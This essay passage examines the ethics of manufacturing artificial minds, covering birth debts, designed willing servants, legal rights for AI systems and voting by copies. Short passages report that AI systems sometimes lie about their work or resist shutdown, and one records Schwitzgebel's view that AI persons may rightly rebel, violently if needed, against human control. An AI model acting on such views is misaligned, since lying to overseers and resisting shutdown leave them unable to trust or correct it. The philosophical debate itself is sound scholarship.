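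Competition can make free minds look less affordable than they are. Suppose a mind costs $200,000 to build, and a firm can pay up to $100,000 in extra rent for the machine it runs on if the firm owns the mind, but only $40,000 if it leaves the mind free. Once firms that own their minds bid the extra rent above $40,000, a firm that wants to make free minds can't get a machine, and it can truthfully say that it had to choose between owning the mind and not making it. But if the law stopped every firm from owning minds, no firm making this design could bid more than $40,000 extra, and the same machines could run free minds. Companies would eventually build fewer machines because rents were lower, so some minds would still go unmade, though far fewer than the firms' accounts would suggest.

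### Debts for benefits nobody asked for

A maker that frees a mind it created may still want its money back. Nozick's rule against charging people for things they never asked for suggests that the mind owes nothing. Scott Alexander's *Infinite Debt* describes a case that suggests it may owe something. You are lying unconscious in the desert, dying of thirst. A selfish man drives by who will take you to a hospital only if he expects to get $100 for it. He guesses that you will pay, takes you there, and asks for the money when you wake up.

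Alexander thinks most people would feel some obligation to pay, especially if the man had driven hundreds of miles out of his way or had already paid a $50 doctor's bill. If people in your position never paid, selfish drivers would leave them to die. So it is good to be someone who pays such debts, as long as you still end up better off. The same could be true of the mind that owes $210,000 and keeps $30,000, because a firm that expected it to refuse would never have built it.

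However, you were already alive and in danger when the driver found you, so he was more like Shiffrin's rescuer than like the man with the gold. You can reasonably say what you would have agreed to if you had been awake, but the mind had no earlier life in which it could have wanted anything. The driver also had to guess what sort of person you were, whereas a factory can build in the willingness to pay.

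Feeling an obligation to pay is also different from owing a debt that someone may collect by force. If you refuse to give the driver his $100, he can reasonably think badly of you, but he can't lock you up until you work it off. Similarly, a mind might have good reason to thank its maker and send some money, even if the maker had no right to seize the mind's wages.

The size of such a debt is also hard to determine. One of Alexander's patients, who could no longer live alone, wanted her son to look after her because she had worked hard to raise him. Alexander imagined her extending this argument: after two decades of care, she could tell him to quit his job, move to Michigan and divorce his wife, and he might still owe her more. Most people would say that he should at least visit her at Christmas, but Alexander admitted that he couldn't explain where such a small debt comes from. It is easier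 to argue that the son owes her nothing or everything.

A maker that charges for the value of life faces the same problem, but charging for costs at least sets a limit. The driver could fairly ask for the doctor's bill and something for his trouble, and a firm that spent $200,000 could likewise ask for $210,000. It couldn't ask for $239,000 on those grounds just because the mind would still be glad to be alive with $1,000 left.

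Alexander also suggests why parents might give up even a limited claim. Every parent was once a child, so people might all agree to release their children from debt on condition that their own parents release them. A factory was never a child and has nothing to gain from that bargain, but a mind that went on to make other minds would. It might feel more obliged to give them a good start than to repay the firm. One of Alexander's readers quotes a novel by Lois McMaster Bujold in which a character says the same of human families, that the debt to parents can't be repaid and passes down to the next generation.

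A debtor may care as much about being able to finish paying as about the amount. Alexander wondered how many libertarians who resent a 5% tax rise would happily accept a permanent 60% rate on the rich if paying it settled their whole debt to society. For the same reason, a mind might rather pay off a $210,000 debt than give up a smaller share of its income for life.

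## What do the two principles imply for artificial minds built to serve?

Kavka's slave child would rather be free, and a mind with a birth debt would rather keep its wages. A firm that designs artificial minds may be able to avoid such complaints by choosing what its minds want. Suppose it makes a mind that enjoys bookkeeping more than anything else and is glad every day to be alive. This mind meets Hanson's first condition at almost no cost to the firm. It also needs no overseer, so the firm avoids the expense that made slavery unprofitable in many skilled jobs. This arrangement resembles Hanson's gratitude and shared-goals arrangements, except that the firm has installed the goal.

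Self-ownership, like efficiency, allows a firm to build a mind that wants to serve it. The mind could own itself, owe nothing and be free to leave, and it would still keep the firm's books for the price of its electricity because it was built to want that work. Efficiency is measured by adding up people's wants, and self-ownership protects the choices they make based on those wants. Neither principle has a rule for a bargain in which one side decided what the other would want.

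### Petersen's case for willing servants

The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks such bargains can be acceptable. In *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), he defends building robots that are as intelligent as humans and designed to want to do jobs humans dislike. His example is a robot that gets as much pleasure from freshly washed clothes as people get from sex, and arrives at your home hoping to do laundry. He accepts that this robot would be a person and that enslaving a person is wrong. But he thinks slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, and the robot wants to work.

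Petersen attaches conditions to this permission. The maker must give the robot its wants from the start, because overwriting an existing person's wants would wrong that person. If the robot reasons its way out of its love of laundry, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating, anyone who makes it carry on is a slaveholder. If people stop needing clean clothes, they can't simply leave the robot with nothing to wash. Petersen is also strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. He thinks paying for a robot's creation would give a family no more title to it than paying an obstetrician gives parents to a baby, so the family would lose its money if the robot left.

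A firm can therefore rely on Petersen's argument if it is willing to let its minds leave and confident that they will stay, but not if it wants to own them.

In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen developed the argument with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which makes a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. One button combines a couple's DNA to make an ordinary baby. Another makes a person who dislikes tobacco or loves mathematics, which many parents already try to achieve through upbringing. A third makes someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and a fourth makes someone who loves folding laundry. Each button has a twin that makes a similar person out of metal and plastic. Petersen looked for the point where pressing a button becomes wrong and found no good reason to put it before the laundry button.

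People usually object that the launderer isn't free because somebody else chose what it would want. Petersen replies that nobody chooses their first wants. Humans are born wanting food, and a Labrador really does want to fetch, even though breeders gave it that desire. He imagines that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produces humans who are born with a powerful love of helping others. It would be strange to say that these people lack freedom. But the Person-o-Matic could make an exact duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, two physically identical people differ in freedom only because of where they came from.

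The launderer's life might also seem a poor one. John Stuart Mill wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and the launderer seems like the satisfied fool. But Mill's test for the higher pleasure was which one people prefer after trying both, and the launderer might watch a good production of Shakespeare and still prefer doing laundry. Petersen adds a version of the non-identity defence. Even if the launderer's life is worse than a sculptor's, it could never have been the sculptor, so its maker hasn't deprived it of anything. He concedes that it may be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor. But he points out that anyone who objects to low pleasures should also regret the birth of every dolphin, and that making a launderer as well as a sculptor only adds a contented life to the world.

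Petersen admitted he couldn't always shake the feeling that there was "something ethically fishy here". In 2007 he had also warned that people would have a strong financial incentive to believe his conclusion, and that intelligent people once thought they had good arguments for human slavery. He recommended leaving a wide margin for error.

### Self-respect and the chance to want something else

In a comic novel by Douglas Adams, a talking cow comes to a restaurant table, recommends parts of its own body to the diners, and leaves to shoot itself so that they can have steak. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, use this cow to argue against Petersen. The cow consents and is happy, but it values its life less than the diners' meal even though its mind is as good as theirs. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for giving it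 the intelligence of an equal and a character that prevents it from seeing itself as one.

They conclude that any AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have a proper sense of its own worth. Their imaginary butler, Robo-Jeeves, lacks that sense. He would burn off his legs to make his owner smile, and he agrees with whatever politics the owner holds. If the owner irrationally prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, Jeeves has to go along with these circular preferences.

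Petersen can partly answer this, because he defended service, not suicide, and thought that the cow's case was probably impermissible. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that service and early death tend to go together. If a bomb shelter has room for only Jeeves or his owner, Jeeves will gladly give the place to his owner.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) applies the objection to a gentler servant. Klara, the narrator of a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, is an "Artificial Friend" devoted to a disabled girl. Her existence makes several people happier and nobody unhappy. Schwitzgebel still calls her creation "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity" and thinks that planters in the American South could only have hoped to own so perfect a slave. Most of us agree that it is bad to ignore other people's moral worth, and he thinks it would be odd to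 make an exception for our own. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and thought that every one of them deserved respect, it would be strange to change your mind about one of them on noticing that it was you.

Schwitzgebel thinks humble work is compatible with self-respect. He describes a man who has cleaned up in his university's cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s and has never looked for a grander job, because he enjoys the work and it suits him. A robot could have the same attitude to laundry. It might love clean sheets, take no interest in pleasing anyone, and refuse to wash for a family that was rude to it. So the self-respect objection is strong against makers who build in deference, but much weaker against those who build in a taste for useful work.

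Schwitzgebel and Garza's second rule for such cases is that a mind able to reflect on its values should get time and varied experience in which to do so, and the chance to end up with different ones. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that wakes up in orbit and immediately plunges, ecstatic, into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It defers to nobody and its mission is worthwhile. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, slowly becomes interested in solar science, and eventually makes the same plunge for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is freer because it had years to consider other lives. Petersen would probably reject Sun Probe too, since he thought it wrong to make people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them.

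That chance would be expensive. Suppose a firm can make a laundry mind for $100,000, and giving it a two-year youth adds $40,000. Suppose also that one mind in five grows up wanting to do something else, and the firm has no claim on those that leave. Five minds then cost $700,000 and provide four workers, so each worker costs the firm $175,000 instead of $100,000. The fifth mind's new career may be just as valuable to the world, but the firm doesn't get paid for it.

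Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that minds with unpredictable values would be less useful to humans and more dangerous. Schwitzgebel adds that AI persons must be free to reject human values and even to rebel, violently if necessary, against severe enough oppression. This conflicts with much AI safety research, which tries to ensure that powerful systems won't act against human interests. He also fears that such a system could cause human extinction. Anyone who shares both this fear and his concern for the freedom of AI persons has a good reason not to make such minds at all, and he and Garza thought this might be wise.

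### The maker's motives

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that making artificial servants impairs their autonomy, by which he means their ability to govern themselves. He accepts nearly all of Petersen's points and holds that the impairment occurs even when the servants enjoy their work, never have to do wrong, can leave at any time, and had no earlier desires for anyone to overwrite.

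One of Bales's reasons is that such a servant has no wants of its own. It vacuums because a human wants a clean floor. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Even she must have some wishes of her own, whereas the servant has none.

Bales's other reason is a response to Petersen's reply that nobody chooses their first desires. Bales agrees that a desire can be fully your own even if something outside you caused it, and he doubts that humans would be any less autonomous if a god had designed them. But he objects to a maker directing another mind's whole life towards the maker's own convenience. This treats the mind as a tool, which is a kind of disrespect that a firm can show but evolution can't.

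Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show that history matters. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed, until the dean secretly hypnotises her and gives her a psychology like Ann's. The two women now think and act alike, but it is natural to say that only Ann governs herself. Petersen can agree, because he had already ruled out cases like Beth's, in which someone had other wants before the interference. The story shows that where a want came from can matter, but not that a mind with no earlier wants has suffered the same wrong.

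Bales also considers Mele's view that implanting a desire in someone compels them if they can't get rid of it. Humans can't shed their desire for food, but they have many other desires and acquire more as they grow up. A mind that wants only to serve has nothing that could lead it to change. A mind with a wider range of interests, some of which it could drop, might therefore be autonomous even if its maker ensured that it liked to help. Bales gives a similar answer about Labradors. They have many desires that nobody bred into them for human benefit, and they often want to keep fetching long after the human wants to stop.

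The philosopher Bartek Chomanski thinks the wrong in making a willing servant lies entirely in the maker's character. He concedes that on some accounts the servant would be fully autonomous, and that making it might do more good than harm. But he thinks that someone who designs another person to want whatever suits the designer has the vice of manipulativeness, like an advertiser whose subliminal messages nearly always work. The charge doesn't require the servant to be worse off than it would otherwise have been, so the non-identity defence doesn't answer it. *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, a reply to Chomanski, argues that the charge applies to far more kinds of artificial persons than servants. It may therefore condemn too much, since a maker who gives a mind a love of mathematics, or makes it kind, has also decided what somebody else will want.

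Petersen's duplicate is a good argument against the view that designed minds can't be free, but it does less to defend the firm that designs them. Two minds can be equally free even if only one has a maker who behaved badly, just as two people can have identical scars even if only one was assaulted and has a complaint against someone. And when a mind's deepest wants are exactly those that earn money for its maker, it has a reason to examine them that humans don't have for examining their hunger, because human hunger didn't evolve to make money for anyone.

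These objections support limits on how firms may design minds more than they support a ban on useful ones. Most of them would not apply to a laundry mind that had other interests, could lose its taste for laundry, and could afford to live elsewhere, but Robo-Jeeves would have none of these features. The maker would also keep some responsibility for how things turned out. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argued in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people would probably owe more to AI persons they had made than to human strangers. In Hanson's market, by contrast, the mind usually starts out owing something to its maker.

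Hanson's first condition would also need changing, because a maker could satisfy it by building a mind that is miserable but approves of its own creation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that people should avoid making such a mind. They don't think giving an AI particular motives is generally wrong, and they think an AI able to give informed consent should work only if it consents. But they warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard if somebody engineered it, or if one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

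### Rights that pay for themselves

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have legal rights because this would benefit humans. Their essay for Windfall Trust is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can think and plan about as well as people. They expect such systems to be partly misaligned, sometimes pursuing goals that humans don't want. The argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

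Salib and Goldstein think that leaving these systems as company property would waste much of what they could do, in four ways.

- A system has little reason to work well if its owner takes everything it earns.
- For the same reason, it has little incentive to invent anything.
- Its owner may keep it away from its most valuable work. OpenAI, for instance, would be unlikely to let its best model do research for its competitor Anthropic. And without wages to compare, a system as able as Einstein might spend its time answering customers' questions.
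- The law can't hold the system to a promise or make it pay for damage, so it has to act on some human who may have little control over it.

One proposed remedy would give AGIs legal protection against threats and harm, as well as property and contract rights. It would also let makers keep a share of the AGIs' earnings, which full self-ownership would forbid.

Much of their evidence comes from human history. They cite research finding that the end of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86% and its total output by nearly 18%. After Soviet collectivisation, about 3% of the sown land stayed in private hands, but it produced 40% to 60% of the country's food.

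American emancipation fits Salib and Goldstein's argument less well, because on Hornbeck and Logan's figures it reduced output, and the gain came from ending the harms enslaved people had suffered. If the workers are AI systems and only benefits to humans count, that gain is excluded and only the lost output remains. Salib and Goldstein accept that unfree labour often made its owners rich, but they claim it made everyone else poorer.

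They also accept that AI rights would make humans worse off at first. Suppose that AI systems with rights end up consuming half of everything the economy produces. Humans are better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been if companies had owned the systems. If rights raise growth from 3% a year to 5%, this takes about 36 years. If they raise it only to 3.5%, it takes about 143 years, and nobody who voted for the change will live to benefit. Governments could shorten the wait by taxing wealthy AI systems, as Salib and Goldstein propose, though heavy taxes would weaken the incentives meant to produce the growth.

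The case for these rights depends on the size of the gains. A firm that learned to make willing servants would remove the first two sources of waste, because a mind that loves its work doesn't need wages to do it well. The firm could reduce the third by renting its minds to the highest bidder. Salib and Goldstein would answer that nobody knows how to make such servants reliably. They note that current systems sometimes lie about what they have done or resist being turned off, and they expect AGIs to have the same problem without a fundamental breakthrough. If that breakthrough came, though, the economic argument for freeing the minds would be much weaker, just when their makers had the most control over them.

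Even now, the economic argument wouldn't support rights for some minds. Rights would add little to growth if given to a mind that could suffer but couldn't understand a contract, or to a musician whose work never covered its costs. Self-ownership doesn't depend on output, although it too may leave out a mind that can't plan. But the economic argument has a practical advantage, because voters might accept rights for artificial workers as a way to become richer, even if Caplan is right that most people would feel little sympathy for them.

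### Copies, wages and votes

Most of the rights humans have developed in societies where new people took nine months to gestate and many years to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a lifetime as the human population does in several centuries. Each new mind might also need very few resources. In one case they consider, the energy that supports one human for a month would run ten digital minds for a year. Giving that energy to the minds would then provide 120 times as much life, which is a strong argument for doing so when energy is scarce.

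Welfare payments show the difficulty. Suppose a government has $1 trillion a year to share equally among 100 million people, so each receives $10,000. Factories then make 900 million minds with the same entitlement, and the payment falls to $1,000. A digital mind might live comfortably on that, but a human would starve. The government could pay humans more than it pays minds that matter just as much, or it could restrict how many minds anyone makes. Shulman and Bostrom think it would need some combination of the two, and that each would violate a principle many people hold about human beings.

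Voting raises a similar problem. In a town of 10,000 voters, a rich candidate could win by making 10,001 copies of a loyal supporter the night before the election. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. One remedy is for a person and all their copies to share a single vote. This would stop the candidate, but a copy that then lived separately for thirty years would have almost no say in the laws that governed it.

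Self-ownership doesn't itself give a mind the right to vote or receive welfare. A libertarian could let every mind keep its wages and run its own life without promising it public money. But self-owning minds could still push wages down until humans had to live off their property. Shulman and Bostrom note that if the minds could vote, they would be an enormous majority and control the system of property rights.

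Copying also creates a problem for the right to sell oneself. A mind that owned itself could sell copies of itself. If a mind that had cost $1 million to train as a lawyer sold copies to anyone for $1,000, nobody would pay to train the next one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict such sales so that investors still have a reason to pay for training. The restriction would resemble copyright, except that it would stop a mind from selling copies of itself.

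Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both do very well. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to the digital minds that would benefit most, and giving those minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The third option is almost as good as the second for anyone who wants the greatest total well-being. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as the first, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger than it is today. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing humanity should control a much larger share, perhaps 10%.

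Humans would need some assurance that the minds would keep such a bargain. One suggestion in the earlier paper is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to engineer this consent, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, because there may be no natural default. A careful designer might also add respect for humans without causing the mind inner conflict or interfering with the rest of its life.

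This is a milder version of the willing servant. Bales's complaint about minds that want only to serve wouldn't apply, since these minds would mostly pursue their own interests. Schwitzgebel's complaint would apply, at least if the designer made the minds unable to reconsider their respect for human property. If they could reconsider it, humans would have to rely on the minds continuing to find the bargain fair, and 0.01% would be easier to defend to them than 10%.

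### Existing AI systems

People disagree about whether any current AI system is a mind. Bales reports that many people think today's systems are unlikely to matter morally, while Bostrom and Shulman argue that, under several popular theories, some current systems could have a small degree of awareness and moral status. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone will settle the question within twenty years.

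He and Garza recommend that developers avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear, because every way of treating such a system is risky. If people treat robots as equals, firefighters might let five humans die to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. People who treat the robots as equipment may be keeping slaves. Developers have kept building systems whose status philosophers dispute, and the dispute has had little effect on the law, which still treats AI systems as property.

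An Idaho law of 2022 denies legal personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. A Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it for a similar list. Neither law makes an exception for a system that turns out to be conscious. Legislators would probably have to amend these laws before an AI system in either state could hold property or make contracts in its own name, as Salib and Goldstein propose.

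A few protections have come from developers. Bostrom and Shulman had urged AI companies to appoint someone to look after the interests of digital minds, and to store enough data to reconstruct their most advanced systems later. They thought 0.1% of the cost of running a system might be a reasonable amount to spend on this storage. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status.

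Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued in 2025 that work on the welfare of AI models was premature and dangerous, partly because it would encourage people to believe that chatbots are conscious. People who take the possibility of AI minds more seriously can object that existing welfare measures do very little. A model that can end an abusive conversation still can't choose its work or keep any of what it earns, and its stored weights remain the company's property. Bostrom and Shulman observed that current training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, since developers don't obtain informed consent, frequently replace one system with another, and make no provision for releasing a system that comes to want something else.

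## Can either principle be shown to be arbitrary?

Hanson and his libertarian critics have each accused the other of holding a principle without good reason. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed ways a factory could recover the cost of making a mind, then reported that some libertarians consider it a basic ethical principle that nobody may begin life in debt, partly owned by shareholders or physically restrained. He feared that this was "merely arrogant presumption that our ways must be best". Humans make new people mostly through reproduction, and he thought many humans were horrified by the prospect that future people might not.

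Caplan makes the opposite charge in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, his opening statement for a public debate on liberty and efficiency on 14 April 2009. He asked the audience to imagine a world containing only a millionaire cannibal, Hannibal, a slave trader, and 10,000 penniless orphans whom the trader owns. The trader has no use for the orphans but likes money. Caplan said that by Hanson's standard the best outcome is for Hannibal to get all the orphans and eat them. In another of Caplan's examples, six trillion Nazis would each pay $1 for a genocide and six million Jews would each pay $100,000 to prevent it, so the gains exceed the losses by $5.4 trillion. According to Caplan, Hanson would accept the conclusion of any such example, and his only defence would be that he was "Merely serving as an advisor to help people get what they want".

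Caplan thought these cases discredited every "one-sentence" moral theory, not just efficiency. He preferred to start from judgments nobody doubts, such as that it would be wrong for him to walk over and punch Hanson. It would also be wrong to punch anyone else in the room, but it wouldn't be wrong to punch Hanson if he had agreed to a boxing match. From cases like these, Caplan concluded that it is normally wrong to start using violence and normally wrong to take people's property without their consent. He included "normally" because a rule with no exceptions would forbid breathing out carbon dioxide near people who hadn't agreed to it.

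The same method can overturn popular views. Caplan (2009) considered the belief that employers shouldn't be free to discriminate. Almost everyone thinks that workers may discriminate between employers. Because the two cases look alike and the judgement about workers is firmer, he gave up the belief about employers. A reader replied that employers have more bargaining power. Caplan answered that someone whose partner can't bear to live without them has far more power than most employers, yet almost nobody would force that person to stay.

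Both of Caplan's grotesque examples rely on measuring the victims' losses by what they could pay. The orphans have no money, so they can't outbid Hannibal, who wants to eat them. But in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, posted on the day of the debate, Hanson measures losses by willingness to accept, and no sum would make an orphan willing to be eaten. If the orphans are alive in the status quo, letting Hannibal eat them is therefore inefficient by Hanson's own formula.

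The formula doesn't free the orphans, however. Freedom would be a gain for them, so the formula measures it by their willingness to pay, which is zero because they have nothing. The trader would want at least some payment to give them up. The formula therefore keeps them alive but enslaved, much as it left Agatha with whoever owned her at the start, which makes Caplan's slave trader a better counterexample than his cannibal.

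### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Calling a principle arbitrary can mean that its defenders have no reason for drawing a line where they do. It can mean that they believe it only because of how they evolved or grew up. It can also mean that the principle depends on a starting point nobody has argued for, or that its defenders will keep it despite any counterexample. Each complaint applies to both principles to some degree.

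| Meaning of "arbitrary" | Complaint against efficiency | Complaint against self-ownership |
|---|---|---|
| No reason for where the line falls | Why should a rich person's dollar count the same as a poor person's, and why measure from the status quo? | Why protect minds that can plan but not minds that can only suffer, and how great a benefit justifies breaking a right? |
| History or evolution explains the belief | Technical training may make people like it | Human parents seldom expect repayment, so birth debts seem unnatural |
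| An unargued starting point | It is good for people to get what they want | Each person has authority over themselves |
| Immunity to counterexample | Hanson, by Caplan's account, accepts any result | Strict libertarians do the same, and moderate ones can call any awkward case an exception |

If every moral view has an unargued starting point, having one can't count against one principle more than the other. Giubilini (2015), in *Don't Mind the Gap*, calls this kind of defence a "companions-in-guilt" argument. Caplan used it in the debate when he responded to the demand for proof by asking whether Hanson could prove his own view.

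The philosopher Michael Huemer, who won Caplan over to this approach as a student, gives a fuller defence in Bet On It's *Inescapable Intuition*. He starts political arguments from premises such as that nobody should attack, rob or enslave people without a good reason. Critics object that some past societies would have disagreed. Huemer replies that it would be worse to start from premises that seem doubtful or that only the partisans of one ideology accept. Hardly any moral premise has seemed true in every culture, he argues, and none seems true to everyone, including psychopaths, but somebody who starts from no moral premises will reach no moral conclusions. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Huemer also compares intuition to memory, which people don't stop trusting altogether just because they can't check it without using it.

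Hanson thinks this makes things too easy for people with strong opinions. In Overcoming Bias' *Intuiting Too Much*, he complains that when other people's intuitions conflict with Caplan's, Caplan sides with his own because his intuition tells him to. Caplan comes close to admitting this in a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Gums Bullet*. There Caplan defends relying on his prior, meaning what he believed before hearing the evidence, because "my prior is special (laugh if you must!)". Hanson's complaint about how confident Caplan should be is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that satisfying wants is good.

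A defender of efficiency might say that the monstrous cases never arise, perhaps because owning people is never profitable. In *Haunted By the Hitler Hypothetical*, Caplan treats that reply as accepting the conclusion, since it doesn't deny what the theory implies if such a case does arise. But his own rules are vague, which makes them hard to refute. He never lists the good reasons for violating someone's liberty, so he can classify almost any awkward case as an exception. He said he would rather be "vaguely right than precisely wrong".

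Caplan isn't troubled by the missing line. He asks on Econlib how many lives a person would have to save to justify murdering one innocent, and says people have clear answers for numbers below five, which settles almost every real case. Those answers are less useful here, because a law on mind factories could affect whether millions of minds exist. Some lines need no defence. As Huemer observes in Bet On It's *Two Intuitionist Insights*, nobody is puzzled that destroying a human being is worse than destroying a clod of dirt. But people can reasonably be puzzled about when a firm's hardware becomes someone the firm can't own, as the problem of makers' ownership showed.

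### Money weights and baselines

Adding up dollars gives every dollar equal weight, which is one choice of weights among many. Sunstein's *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2013) gives the example of Jones, a wealthy man who already has a good television and would pay $1,000 for a new one, though he wouldn't gain much from it. Smith is poor, has no television and would greatly enjoy one, but would pay only $75. Cost-benefit analysis favours Jones. Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) describes a method that gives more weight to poor people's dollars, and cites estimates that a dollar is worth thirteen times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. With that weight, Smith's bid counts as $975 and he narrowly loses, but with a weight of fourteen it counts as $1,050 and he wins.

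There is a reason to count everyone's dollars equally. If Smith got the television, he would gladly sell it to Jones for $500, and both men would be better off. It would be simpler to give Jones the television and Smith the cash. But this defence works only if Smith actually gets the cash, and Liscow argues in *Is Efficiency Biased?* that many efficient policies give more to the rich without making them pay for it.

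The defence fails completely for a mind that its maker owns, because the maker also owns any cash the mind receives. Changing the weights doesn't help either. Even if each of the mind's dollars counted thirteen times as much, the mind would have no money of its own to bid.

The choice of baseline therefore matters more. *On Liberty vs. Efficiency* is about people in conflict who can make a deal, fight, or do nothing. Hanson's baseline is what each person would get without a deal, because an adviser who wants them all to accept one has to offer each of them more than that. This baseline makes sense when a railway and its neighbour argue about night trains, because the law already determines what happens if the talks fail. It doesn't help people decide what the law should be, which is why White found that efficiency couldn't rank slavery against free labour.

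Measuring gains against the outcome of a fight instead would favour whoever was likely to win. A mind on its maker's machine would lose, because the maker can switch it off, so any deal that left the mind slightly better off than dead would count as a gain. The usual weights and baseline are reasonable for the disputes economists normally advise on, but they become arbitrary when used to decide who should own a new mind at the start.

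### Does reproduction explain the dislike of birth debts?

Hanson's explanation of the libertarian rule is plausible. Natural selection probably favoured parents who cared for their children without expecting repayment, so people think it normal for children to start life owing nothing. A species whose young came from factories might find this as strange as we find being born in debt. Utilitarians explain away inconvenient intuitions in a similar way. Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who says evolution explains people's discomfort at pushing a fat man in front of a trolley to prevent more deaths.

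But explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, distinguishes evidence that an intuition is false from evidence that it is unreliable. If I learn that evolution made me think incest is wrong, I have less reason to rely on that thought, but no new reason to think incest is permissible. Similarly, if Hanson is right about reproduction, libertarians should be less sure that birth debts are wrong, but he hasn't given anyone a reason to think they are acceptable.

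His explanation also fits the history badly. Humans have always had children in the same way, yet for centuries English and American law gave parents a claim on their children's earnings, and slave societies treated babies as property from birth. If reproduction alone produced the intuition, people should have had it all along. Growing up in a modern liberal society explains the intuition better, but gives little more reason to trust it. One of Caplan's readers noted that Americans had very different intuitions about slavery 150 years earlier.

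Strict libertarians do not presume that "our ways" are best either. Children today are born into countries whose public debts they will help repay, governments take a share of most people's income, and parents physically restrain toddlers every day. Hanson says that current practice includes elements of all his arrangements, and a strict libertarian objects to some of them.

Caplan's method exposes a different weakness in the rule. Most people are surer that a newborn citizen may one day have to pay taxes than that nobody may start life with a financial obligation. If they reason as Caplan did about employers, they should abandon or at least narrow the ban on birth debts. They have less reason to abandon the ban on owning people, because few people hold a firmer belief that conflicts with it.

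### Simple rules for noisy intuitions

Hanson once told people who worry about the ethics of future technology to "Beware the easy confidence of advising worlds far from your knowledge or consequence." Caplan, in *Caplan-Hanson Debate Redux?*, asked why someone so humble about facts was so confident in one moral principle. Overcoming Bias' *Minimal Morality* contains something like an answer, which is that Hanson favours a simple principle because he has so little faith in moral judgement.

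Hanson compares moral intuitions to measurements. If ten measurements are very accurate, a scientist can draw a curve that bends to pass close to all of them. If they contain large errors, a bending curve will mostly follow the errors, and a straight line will probably predict the next measurement better. He thinks moral intuitions contain large errors because they depend on how someone frames a question and differ widely within and between cultures.

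Hanson therefore looks for the simplest pattern in them. Acts such as picking up a dropped pencil, skipping a dull magazine article and scratching an itch suggest to him that it is usually fine to do what you want, to get what you want, if no one else cares. He thinks this leads to a standard close to efficiency. Even the rule against lying fits, since people defend it by saying that liars usually gain less than the people who believe them lose. Hanson isn't sure that true morality is this simple, but he doesn't trust the evidence enough to accept anything much different.

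In *Hanson on Morality* (Bet On It), Caplan replied that everybody always does what they want, so a moral rule has to identify when that isn't fine. He thought Hanson's whole theory depended on the word "usually". Another critic doubted that picking up a pencil was a moral case at all. Replying to a different reader on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that an imaginary person, Joe, usually thinks it morally better for Ann to get what she wants too, if nobody else cares.

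But even if Joe is right, his judgement supports only Pareto improvements. The cost-benefit test also approves changes that hurt someone, and no example in which nobody else cares can justify those changes. Such examples don't cover an owned mind that would rather be free, because that mind cares a great deal about the outcome.

Simplicity doesn't favour efficiency over self-ownership either. "Each person owns themselves" is at least as short as "maximise the sum of willingness to pay", and it requires fewer estimates. Hanson had made a more cautious version of the argument from simplicity in *Why health is not special*, where he wrote that expecting more error should make people prefer simpler principles, and that this "might, but need not" lead them to one as simple as utilitarianism.

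The argument does weaken Caplan's use of grotesque cases. *A Summary of Nicholas Beckstead's Writing on Bayesian Ethics* describes the philosopher's similar argument that the more bias we expect in moral intuitions, the less weight we should give to counterexamples. By that reasoning, one case about a cannibal shouldn't defeat a theory that fits thousands of ordinary cases. Slavery is different because a law on created minds would have to decide that very case.

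Statisticians can deal with noisy data by fitting a simple line, but they can also estimate an unknown value by averaging the known values nearest to it. The nearest known cases to a created mind are probably children, apprentices, debtors and slaves. Most people's judgements about those cases would rule out ownership, while leaving room for guardianship and perhaps a limited debt. A simple line also doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. If every thermometer reads two degrees too high, the line will be two degrees too high.

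### Huemer's tests for intuitions

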